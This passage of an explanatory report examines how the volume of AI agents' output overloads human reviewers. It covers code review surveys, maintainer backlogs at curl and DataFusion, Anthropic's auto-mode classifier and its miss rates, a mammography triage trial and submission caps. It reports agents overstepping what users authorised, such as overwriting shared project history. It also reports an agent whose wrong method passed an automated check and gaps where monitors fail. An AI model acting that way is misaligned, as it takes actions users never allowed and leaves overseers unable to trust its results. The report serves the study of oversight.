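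More than three times as many people agreed as disagreed that they had found it hard to keep up with reviews. Keeping up had become harder for 56 per cent and easier for 22 per cent since developers began writing code with AI.

| Reviewer's experience | Happens at least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often than before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
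| Felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain or justify the change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The same kinds of mistake kept appearing | 23% | 24% | 32% |

The comparisons with the past are less precise than the size of the survey suggests, because Newman and colleagues asked only about 240 to 320 people each of these questions. The comparisons also depend on respondents' memories.

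Many reviewers are therefore checking less thoroughly by their own standards. But 71 per cent also said they now concentrate more on higher-level matters such as a change's design and purpose. The survey did not measure whether reviewers catch more or fewer serious problems when they stop reading every line and think harder about these matters.

The interviews suggest some reasons for silent approvals. One developer said that colleagues in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review". Another used to read code from reliable colleagues lightly, but can no longer tell how closely they have looked at it, so every change now needs as much scrutiny as an intern's. A third described an AI-written fix to a mail product, which the team realised only after merging would cause a new fault in how people normally viewed their mail. Reviewers missed faults before AI too, and the interviews cannot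 show whether they now miss more.

The interviews and the survey differ on some points. Interviewees complained of authors who ignored their comments, wasted their time and let agents repeat old mistakes. In the survey, more people said these problems had become rarer than said they had become more common. Newman and colleagues suggest the interviewees had a worse experience because they reviewed so much, and because one of the two code collections they came from contains a lot of old code, which AI handles poorly. The interviews alone would give the wrong impression of the company as a whole.

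The survey may also be unrepresentative, since more than nine in ten of the people invited did not answer. The most overloaded reviewers may have been too busy to answer, or they may have been more likely to answer because they wanted to complain.

In a smaller survey, LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, asked 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe about code review. Kerner (2026) reports the results in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, a VentureBeat article. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits if companies believe their human reviewers are overstretched. Although 82 per cent of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code, 58 per cent said they understood the intent of such code but not every detail. Another 11 per cent mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests.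 Only 22 per cent said their organisation tracks defects that reach users, so most of these organisations would struggle to tell whether less thorough review was letting more defects through.

### Tiredness

In Newman and colleagues' survey, 56 per cent of reviewers said that code review drained them more than it used to, and 24 per cent disagreed. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group looked for similar effects outside programming in *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026), a survey of 1,488 full-time workers in the United States. According to Fortune (2026), workers whose AI use required a lot of oversight reported 14 per cent more mental effort, 12 per cent more mental fatigue and 19 per cent more information overload. Some also said they had begun to make more small mistakes.

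These findings are associations between people's answers. Someone with a demanding job may supervise more AI and also be more tired for other reasons, in which case taking the AI away would not help much. HCAMag's *Too much AI causing 'brain fry' among employees* reports that 14 per cent of those who use AI at work said they had experienced "brain fry", which the researchers define as fatigue caused by using or overseeing AI beyond one's mental capacity. To answer yes, a worker has to notice their fatigue and decide that AI caused it.

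Tired reviewers do not necessarily miss more. The testers in Anthropic's approval experiment missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so a company that only asked its reviewers how tired they felt could overlook most of their errors.

### Why AI review did not go with less difficulty

A reviewer can use AI to summarise a change, look for faults or draft comments. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 82 per cent of respondents had personally used AI for review, 78 per cent said it had raised the quality of their reviewing and 68 per cent said it had made them faster.

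Yet people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than people who had never used it, with a correlation of 0.16. Newman and colleagues think that heavy workloads probably lead people to adopt AI. One interviewee, a developer, said they built an agent to help because they had enough reviews to fill an eight-hour day.

The comparison could also miss a real benefit because nearly everybody at the company had some help from AI. Some 93 per cent of respondents, including many who never used AI themselves, had seen an AI review bot comment on changes they were reviewing. To measure the benefit, the company would have to randomly assign AI review to some teams and not others. The survey does show that widespread AI review had not solved the problem by the summer of 2026.

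AI review creates extra work because somebody has to check the comments. Of those who answered questions about AI-generated comments, 89 per cent had checked whether they were valid. Twenty-eight per cent found AI feedback difficult or slow to verify at least half the time, and 54 per cent found that it missed important issues at least that often. One developer let a review agent post comments by itself until colleagues complained that it was too wordy. The developer now runs it privately and sorts through its comments before posting any.

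### Checking an agent's work in a laboratory

A single piece of agent work can be hard to check even when there is no backlog. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents do routine scientific tasks. They divide oversight into auditing the work afterwards, monitoring it as it happens, and steering the agent before it starts.

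A task about fruit flies showed the need for auditing. The agent had to compare how fast flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The correct method is to calculate averages for each fly and then average those across the group. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the range the automatic check accepted. The researchers found the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

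Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, while answering a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. At 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour to read the messages, and perhaps longer to work out which ones mattered.

The lead researcher monitored the work with a simple plot. The task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was moving through the air. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if the two lines on the plot did not, the researcher knew at a glance that something was wrong. But the plot would not reveal every error. One programming language in use counts from zero and another from one, and an agent that overlooked this could attach every label to the wrong video frame while the plot still looked plausible. The researcher was inspecting results, not watching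 an agent live, so this example shows what a useful cue looks like but not whether somebody could act on it in time.

Steering an agent moves some of people's effort to the start, when they write the instructions. The scientists argued over how much of the method to spell out. Short instructions left the agent to make its own assumptions, while long ones made the scientists do much of the thinking and made the test less informative about the agent. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with short instructions but cost more to run with long ones.

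These scientists study agents' failures for a living, so they probably look more carefully than most users would. The fieldwork cannot show how common such errors are. It is also not fully independent of earlier work on oversight, because Passi co-wrote both the interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues and the paper by Mitchell and colleagues. But the fly example shows that a correct answer can come from a wrong method, which neither counting reviewed items nor checking the final number would reveal.

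### Apache DataFusion's backlog

Apache DataFusion is an open-source query engine that other software uses to search and analyse data. Lamb (2026), one of its maintainers, describes its backlog in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*. The project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. Between June and October, the monthly number of people or accounts submitting their first pull request more than tripled.

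On 3 September, one account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours, or about one every 14 minutes. If a maintainer needed an hour to review each, the account created 12 hours of review work. Lamb infers that agents wrote most of the new submissions from short prompts and that few people read them before submitting them. He bases this on such speeds and on accounts that submitted changes to more than 20 projects in a month. The inference is likely correct, but Lamb did not count how many submissions came from agents.

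The maintainers responded with several changes:

- Contributors without permission to merge code may have only three pull requests open at a time, not counting drafts.
- The project asks agents not to submit anything without meaningful human oversight, and closes such submissions sooner.
- Maintainers use a script to identify prolific authors who seem to put in little effort, and close their pull requests if they leave comments unanswered or reply with unedited agent output.
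- Automatic tests run on the contributor's own allowance of computing time instead of the project's.

The last change had the clearest effect. Tests had sometimes waited more than seven hours to start, and the wait fell to minutes. Lamb also began asking for more revisions before anyone merged code. One submission shrank from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191 and became much easier to check.

The number of open pull requests was still climbing when Lamb wrote on 1 December, though it might have risen faster without the limits. A limit on each account cannot control the total while new accounts keep arriving, since a hundred newcomers with three pull requests each can still open 300.

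Lamb also reports that maintainers increasingly approve changes seemingly because an agent has, and believes this has harmed the code. Lamb does not count these approvals or the faults that followed, and acknowledges that people also write plenty of code that solves the wrong problem.

### AI-found flaws in curl and other software

The maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool with billions of installations, have had to handle both false and accurate AI reports of security flaws. Many early reports described functions and crashes that did not exist. The project stopped paying rewards for reported flaws on 1 February 2026, according to *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, the slides for a talk by curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026). By October, Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026) described invented reports as practically gone since the spring. Typical reports were now accurate, though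 far too long.

Better reports did not reduce the work. In May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024 (Stenberg, quoted in Willison, 2026). During a few days in October, about 10 arrived each day, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October. According to the slides, assessing a report takes hours to days, and the better ones take longer. Even at two hours each, 10 reports a day would take 20 hours to assess.

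The most complete count covers a single email to the curl project. In late October the project joined a free scanning service run by Anthropic, and on 5 November it received the email, whose contents were described in the subject line as 45 security vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the maintainers' verdicts on them.

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| A real vulnerability, of low severity | 5 |
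| An ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a proposed fix that would have introduced the flaw it warned about | 1 |

Forty-one of the 45 reports (91 per cent) identified something to fix, but only 11 per cent identified a vulnerability. The maintainers had recently become stricter about what qualifies as a vulnerability, so they might have confirmed more a year earlier. Many of the bugs could occur only in circumstances that no user had encountered. Thirteen days after the email arrived, 11 of the reported bugs still needed attention.

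The load also led curl to accept some additional risk. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) describes key maintainers as overloaded and announces that, from 26 October, the project would handle flaws of low and medium severity in public. More people can then help assess and fix them, but attackers may learn about a flaw before users have the fix. Stenberg accepts this risk for minor flaws and keeps serious ones private. He explicitly attributes this change in security practice to the volume of reports, although there is no evidence so far that it has harmed anyone.

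In the many projects that Anthropic scans, far fewer flaws have been fixed than reported. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes the security company VulnCheck's count of flaws on a public list that Anthropic updated on 2 November. Of these flaws, 217 were marked as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers. It had withdrawn 419 others and marked 1,654 as duplicates. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the number of fixes had risen by only 15 in about two months, while the list had grown by 4,613.

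The list probably understates the fixes. VulnCheck could attribute 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice as many as Anthropic lists as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the list also leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find with Anthropic's model and repair in their own products. Some reports may have been too recent for maintainers to have dealt with them. The low number of fixes is therefore not enough to show that maintainers were overwhelmed or that the reports were not worth acting on.

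Some of the reports have clearly been valuable. According to Stenberg's weekly email of 14 November, curl joined the scanning service because Anthropic had found a high-severity flaw in curl. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Those flaws existed before AI found them, and an attacker might have found them first. Induced load is therefore not necessarily wasted work, and ignoring the reports would leave curl's users exposed.

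### Cheap to send, costly to check

In all these cases, AI has made it much easier to send something, but the recipient still has to understand it before deciding what to do. The sender usually does not pay for the recipient's time.

This can lower the quality of what people send. Suppose a contributor values an accepted change as much as an hour of their time. If the change takes half an hour to write, it is worth submitting only if its chance of acceptance is at least one in two. If an agent reduces the contributor's effort to one minute, a chance of one in 60 is enough. A reviewer who spends half an hour on each submission would need an hour per accepted change in the first case and 30 hours in the second. These figures are for the least promising changes worth submitting, so the average submission would be better, and contributors who care about their reputation would be more selective.

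But curl's experience shows that good submissions can also overload recipients. A maintainer can quickly dismiss an obviously false report, while a plausible one may take a day to assess.

Senders who want to check their own reports can also have too few people to do it. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. The company then launched the service that curl joined, in which maintainers do the sorting. Poireault reports that Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. Unlike the maintainers of DataFusion, these recipients had agreed to the work, but they still had to do the checking that Anthropic could not keep up with.

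An employer that pays both the author and the reviewer has a reason to care about the total cost, but the incentives it sets may still favour the author. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees mentioned a target of merging three pull requests a week, and another said managers made no allowance for review time.

Complaints about this imbalance are common, but their number is a poor guide to its size. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, analysed blog articles and forum threads about code review, including complaints that AI-generated contributions push the work of review onto open-source maintainers. They warn that such posts over-represent outspoken early adopters and companies with something to sell, and that AI may have written some of the posts.

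They also examined public GitHub projects, where the share of merged agent-written pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50 per cent in mid-2025 to about 14 per cent by early 2026. Maintainers may therefore have been doing more of the checking. But in 40.1 per cent of cases, the only person who examined an agent's pull request was the developer who had assigned the agent the task. Independent review looks either more or less common than for human-written code, depending on whether that developer counts as a reviewer.

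Governments can create the same imbalance without any AI agents. Under the Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, Australia's welfare agency compared the income people declared each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person could not explain why, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt. Somebody who earned 26,000 Australian dollars in six months of work, then honestly claimed benefits for the other six, would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight while claiming.

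Before automation, staff investigated about 20,000 such cases a year; afterwards, the agency began about that many a week. This led to calls, disputes and requests for review. People had to find payslips from years earlier to disprove a debt that a computer had calculated in moments. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in 2017 that many people had trouble getting help by phone, and that early letters had left out the number of the dedicated helpline.

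Robodebt is good evidence that automation can transfer checking to the people who receive its output. It is weaker evidence that overload makes reviewers careless, because the agency removed most of the human checking from the start. In 2020 the government announced that it would refund about 470,000 debts, worth 721 million dollars, which put some of the cost on the agency. The Royal Commission into Robodebt concluded in 2023 that the scheme was unlawful.

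## Evidence on ways to reduce or redirect the load

An organisation can hand routine checks to software, send people only the riskiest items, interrupt them less often, or accept less work. It can also help overseers cope with the load as it is. Researchers have tested some of these remedies far more than others. Sorting by risk was tested in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women, while most proposals for helping people who supervise agents have yet to be tested.

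### Letting software approve routine actions

In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, a classifier decides whether an action may go ahead without asking the user. The agent can always read and search files without the classifier's review, since this changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project folder without review, because the user can inspect and undo those edits later. The classifier judges everything else, including shell commands and web requests. While auto mode is on, the software ignores users' standing rules that let almost any command run.

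Anthropic explains that the classifier is itself a language model and works in two stages. It first decides quickly whether to block an action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it looks at the same action again and reasons through the case before making a final decision. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a fluent justification cannot affect its decision. It also treats anything the user did not ask for as unauthorised. If a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", the agent may not delete the copies that colleagues share. When the classifier blocks an action, it tells the agent why, and the agent usually finds another way to do the task.

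Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overstepping actions missed (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

For every 10,000 harmless actions, the second stage cuts the number blocked from about 850 to 40, but it also clears some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. A person could replace the second stage by answering a prompt whenever the first stage flags an action, including the 850 or so harmless ones. To match the software, that person would have to stop nearly nine in ten of the dangerous actions they saw, whereas Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6 per cent.

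The 17 per cent figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. Each case is a real action in which an agent used by Anthropic's staff went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic found these cases because an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the sample omits any that nobody noticed. It also cannot show whether the classifier does better than a careful person, since people had caught some of these actions themselves.

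Anthropic examined dangerous actions that the classifier had failed to block. In most cases, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully, and warns against using it in place of careful review on high-stakes infrastructure.

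For a later comparison of ordinary use, Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Auto mode also did better at every other level of severity.

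These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on what else the safety software flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful, and the software flagged all 63 in both modes. If it also flagged 937 harmless manual sessions, 6.3 per cent of the flagged manual sessions would be seriously harmful. If it also flagged 2,562 harmless sessions in auto mode, the share there would be 2.4 per cent, even though auto mode had not prevented any serious harm.

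Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends that people review actions themselves when changing important live systems, so manual sessions may have included more work that could cause serious harm. But agents work for longer at a time in auto mode, which gives them more chances to do harm in each session. Anthropic could test the effect of the mode by assigning it at random to users willing to accept either, and counting harm across all their sessions.

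### Sending people the riskiest changes

When software approves individual actions, agents finish more work, and somebody has to review the results. *How the Claude Code team does code review*, by Wang and two colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reports that the number of changes added each day to the company's main code repository rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. At five minutes a change, reading 30,000 changes a day would take more than 300 people their whole working day.

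The Claude Code team has software do most of the reading in code review. Claude first tests its own work, and another agent reviews the change with no memory of how Claude wrote it. On each pull request, several agents then look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on whether each reported bug is real. A separate review covers security. The team cannot merge a change until it has dealt with every finding.

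A classifier then estimates how risky the change is and sets whether two people, one person or nobody must approve it. A person must always approve changes to some parts of the code. These include billing, the program that installs updates and the files that control automatic tests, according to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), a critique by the developer paddo. After the merge, Anthropic's staff usually get the change first, and the team can switch it off or undo it quickly.

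The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author. Some changes therefore reach users without any independent human review, as the team intends. In March, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* had reported that AI review raised the share of pull requests with substantive comments from 16 to 54 per cent, but people still made every decision to approve. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a file in which customers can now set how many people must approve changes to each part of their code, and where Claude may approve them.

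From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40 per cent. If merges had exactly doubled and the revert share had fallen by exactly 40 per cent, the total number of reverts would still have risen by a fifth. The article gives no comparison group, and Claude was improving during those months. The revert rate is also a weak measure of harm, especially for a team that can switch off a faulty feature instead of reverting it.

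Wang points out that saving review time achieves nothing if people then spend the same time repairing damage. The team therefore tracks human approvals, human comments and how long each pull request waits for a person. It treats any rise in reverts or incidents as a sign that it has only moved work from review to repair.

Automated review can also create work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. The reviewing agent now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink. InfoQ also notes that nobody on the team has a complete mental picture of the code. Wang accepts that review is also meant to spread knowledge of the code among colleagues, which it cannot do if no colleague reads the change.

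The reviewers in this process are all Claude, so they may all miss the same fault. paddo looked at 51 reviews in which another company's model examined a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them the second model found at least one real bug, and in 29 it found a serious one. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong. These are rough counts from one developer's projects. Of the 29 reviews that found a serious bug, 12 were of a single large pull request, and some of the bugs may have entered the code after Claude's review. A second review by Claude might also have found some of the bugs, but paddo did not report that comparison. In separate tests, however, models repeated their own mistakes from one run to the next, and a different model often avoided them.

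### A randomised trial of sorting by risk

A Swedish breast screening trial tested this idea much better, because researchers assigned women at random and later checked which cancers screening had missed. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's images, as is standard. In the other group, AI software marked suspicious areas on the images and gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 per cent of examinations in the AI group went to a single reader.

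*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

| | Sorted by AI | Standard double reading |
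|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. They therefore found more than twice as many cancers per reading.

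The trial does not show that sorting reduces interval cancers, despite AusDoc's headline. The results are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20 per cent more, so sorting narrowly passed. The evidence is stronger that radiologists found a larger share of the cancers. But some of the extra cancers might never have made the women ill, and finding those would raise the share without helping anybody. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion* that the trial measured neither how often this happened nor deaths from breast cancer.

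MASAI also tested two changes together. The software determined how many people read each examination and showed them where to look. Either change could have caused the improvement, so an organisation that only sorts its reviews may not get the same gain.

A radiologist still read every examination, so the trial supports removing only the second reader, and only from low-risk cases. The Claude Code team sometimes removes the only independent reviewer. Some evidence from mammography supports going further than the trial did. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists (an estimated 2 per cent fewer, with a margin from 7 per cent fewer to 4 per cent more).

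Software teams would struggle to repeat this success because they cannot check their sorting as thoroughly. A mammogram is a standard image, and the software looks for one disease, which usually becomes clear within a few years. Code changes can cause many kinds of damage, and a team may never trace the damage back to a particular change. The Claude Code team partly makes up for this by turning each past incident into a test case, though these cover only faults that somebody has already noticed. According to paddo, the team drops any change to its AI reviewer that does not improve the reviewer's score on these cases.

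People who rely on AI can also do worse when it is wrong. Sánchez describes smaller experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made an incorrect suggestion or missed a cancer. MASAI's totals include any such errors, so the benefits outweighed them in that trial, but they might not with less accurate software.

### Fewer alerts and less frequent messages

Some alerts can be removed. At the teaching hospital described earlier, one combination of blood-thinning drugs set off half of the most serious drug alerts, so a single rule change could have halved those alerts. In a pilot on one unit at Boston Medical Center, Whalen and colleagues changed the default settings of heart monitors to stop alarms that needed no response. Audible alarms fell by 89 per cent (*Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units*, 2014).

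A pilot like this can show that a ward has become quieter, but it can hardly show whether the ward is as safe as before. If the new settings caused one extra missed emergency in every 2,000 patients, a unit that treated 1,000 would probably have none. The pilot also compared one unit before and after the change, so other improvements at the time could have affected the results.

For an agent, the equivalent is a list of actions that never need a prompt. Suppose a user gets 1,000 prompts, two of them dangerous, and the company removes 800 that are always harmless. The dangerous share rises from 0.2 per cent to 1 per cent. The user has less to read and, research on rare targets suggests, would be slightly more likely to notice a dangerous prompt. But it is hard to know which actions are always harmless, because an agent can use the same program to run a test or erase a disk.

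Messages that do matter can sometimes wait and be read in batches. In *Checking Email Less Frequently Reduces Stress* (Kushlev and Dunn, 2015), 124 adults limited themselves to checking email three times a day for one week and checked it as often as they liked for another. They reported less stress in the week with the limit. *Batching Smartphone Notifications Can Improve Well-Being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) randomly assigned 237 people to get phone notifications as usual, in batches or not at all. People who got three batches a day said they felt more attentive, more productive and less stressed. Those who got none saw few of these benefits and were more anxious about missing something.

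Both experiments measured how people said they felt, but not how well they handled their messages. The participants also knew which schedule they were on, so some may have reported less stress because they expected to feel less.

Batching suits finished work better than approval prompts. If an agent's requests arrive evenly and a person answers them once an hour, each request waits half an hour on average, and the agent may be idle while it waits. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent complete a logical unit of work and then showing the person everything it changed. If the agent renamed a function in forty files, the person could then judge one set of changes instead of approving forty edits, and would see how they fit together. This works only for actions the person can still undo. It also makes each review larger, and large changes are already one of reviewers' most common complaints.

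### Limiting what comes in

On 1 October 2026, arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. It described the limit as a stopgap response to AI in its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more papers with little substance. Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, according to the Times Higher Education article *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

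Doubling in two years means growth of about 3 per cent a month, and the October rise was 4.4 per cent, so the total shows no sign of slowing. One month is limited evidence, and submissions might have risen more without the cap. But like DataFusion's limit on open pull requests, the cap cannot stop growth from new submitters. It also doesn't affect people who used to write one paper a month and now write two.

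*Flow-by-Flow* argues that institutions such as patent offices and journals have to limit what they take in. Its author, Hiroki Naito, assumes that the work of review grows by a fixed percentage each year, while the number of reviewers grows more slowly. Under that assumption, hiring, better tools and one-off savings only postpone the date when work exceeds capacity. If the work grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays that date by 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95 per cent cut in the work delays it by only 11.4 years. The effect of slowing the growth, by contrast, builds up over time.

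The next table uses Naito's formula to show how long institutions with different amounts of spare capacity could keep up if the work grew by 30 per cent a year.

| Capacity at the start | No change | Twice as many reviewers | Growth halved to 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more than the work needs | 4 months | 3 years | 8 months |
| Twice what the work needs | 2.6 years | 5.3 years | 5 years |
| Ten times what the work needs | 8.8 years | 11.4 years | 16.5 years |

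Slowing growth is clearly better only for the institution with a lot of spare capacity. One already close to capacity, as institutions with overloaded reviewers tend to be, gains much more time by hiring. A strict cap that stopped growth altogether would be better than either, but the institution would have to turn away or delay more work every year. The argument also depends on reviewers' capacity growing slowly. If software can reliably do a growing share of the checking, as it did in MASAI, capacity might keep pace. Naito replies that when a person is accountable for the result, somebody must also check the software.

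Naito proposes deciding what to limit with a score based on things a computer can count, such as an application's claims and pages. Each count is divided by the median for past applications, and the results are multiplied together, leaving out any count below its median. An application with twice the usual number of claims and twice the usual number of pages would score 4 if both counted equally. Applications with high scores would have to take a slower route, in which a person with a verified identity spends time waiting for each submission. Naito chose waiting over a fee because a rich company could easily pay for thousands of submissions, but no one can buy extra hours in the day.

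Patent offices have already seen how people respond to such rules. In 2008, the European Patent Office introduced a fee for each claim after the fifteenth, and applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. The US patent office adopted a limit on claims in 2007, faced a court challenge, and withdrew the limit in 2009. AI makes it easier to rewrite an application to fit whatever the office counts, which is why Naito combines several counts. In Naito's simulations, the whole scheme typically gains three more years than strengthening review alone, but it usually loses this advantage if applicants learn to get around it within about six years. The simulations rest on assumed figures, and no institution has tried the scheme.

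A company that runs its own agents has a simpler option, since it can tell them to stop. For example, it could let them start new tasks only when fewer than a set number of finished ones await review. The company would lose the work the agents would otherwise have done. That loss may be small if the extra work would only have sat in a queue, but it can be large if the work is valuable, as some reports of AI-found security flaws in curl were.

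### Breaks, pauses and planted errors

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to design agents and jobs around what overseers need. To reduce tiredness, they suggest compulsory breaks, shifts for long tasks, and rotation between different kinds of work. The early vigilance experiments support breaks, but Anthropic's testers did badly even at the start of a session, so rest alone would not prevent most of the misses.

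Rotation could also protect skills if people sometimes did the job without AI. In a study that Sánchez cites, doctors who had been using AI during colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it, compared with 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced. This is the kind of decline that Bainbridge expected, although the study compared two periods and something else may have changed between them.

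A time budget keeps each check thorough. *Flow-by-Flow* suggests limiting the total hours that people spend reviewing, without requiring them to finish everything. The institution would plot daily workload against errors in its records and set the limit below the point where errors start to rise. Patent examiners had nearly the opposite arrangement, since each promotion cut the time allowed per application.

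Other proposals would make people stop and think before they approve. A reviewer might have to record their own opinion before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Mitchell and colleagues concede that people may dislike systems that do this. In laboratory experiments, a delay alone did not help people find rare targets.

Stronger friction changes behaviour, but it can also delay actions that people need to take. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert* (Strom and colleagues, 2010) describes a trial of an alert that made it very hard for doctors to prescribe two drugs that interact dangerously, the blood thinner warfarin and a common antibiotic. Doctors who got the alert gave up the order 57 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent in the control group. The researchers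 ended the trial early because four patients had to wait for treatment they needed. A company that makes dangerous commands very hard to approve should expect that people will at some point need one urgently.

Planted errors can show whether any of these measures works. For years, airport software has added the image of a weapon to X-rays of passengers' real bags, then told the screener that it was a test. Mitchell and colleagues propose doing the same with agents' work and using a missed error as the signal for a break, a change of task or more training. The organisation has to make sure that a missed planted error cannot do damage, either by changing only what the reviewer sees, as in Anthropic's experiment, or by removing the error before anything runs. It also has to vary the errors, because planting one kind mainly helps people find that kind.

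Measuring people this way is a form of surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. A company could use the results to set pay or decide whom to dismiss. Reviewers would then have a reason to focus on spotting the tests, and the catch rate would no longer measure how well they find real errors.

### Whether people should approve routine actions at all

Anthropic thinks software should take over routine approvals. The best argument for this is that, in Anthropic's test, the classifier caught 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that people mostly approved. If attention is scarce, people should focus on plans and risky changes. Sánchez describes a medical trial that gives another reason to doubt the value of adding a person to every decision. Doctors who could consult the AI model GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on difficult diagnoses, those without it scored 74, and the model alone scored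 92.

Mitchell and colleagues reply that people do badly because companies have designed the job badly, giving them two roles at once and tools that show what is convenient for the agent. They describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on approvals as a sign of good work, tired users will teach agents to write confident summaries that are easy to approve. They also repeat Bainbridge's warning about fading skills.

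The classifier's mistakes give their position some support. Most were about what the user had agreed to, which the user knows better than any software. A classifier may also repeat a mistake in every session where the same situation arises, whereas different people tend to miss different things.

But Mitchell and colleagues offer no test in which a better design brought people close to the classifier's catch rate. People would not need to match that rate on every prompt if they saw only the actions that the software flagged as dangerous and possibly unauthorised. This arrangement fits both positions, since Mitchell and colleagues recommend automatic pre-checks and limits that reserve people's attention for real decisions, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Article 14 will also require that someone be able to intervene in high-risk systems in the European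 Union.

The evidence favours the classifier for current routine prompts, because the realistic alternative is a person who clicks "approve". It does not show that people would do equally badly with fewer prompts, a clear account of what each command would change, and no other task to finish. An experiment could test this by giving one group the ordinary prompts and another group these improved conditions, planting the same dangerous commands in both, and comparing each group with the classifier. It should also measure the time people spend, since a design that catches more dangerous commands but takes ten times as long would soon recreate the backlog.

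### Measures an organisation could track

- **Catch rate on planted errors**, separately for each type of error and for early and late in a session, along with the rate of false alarms.
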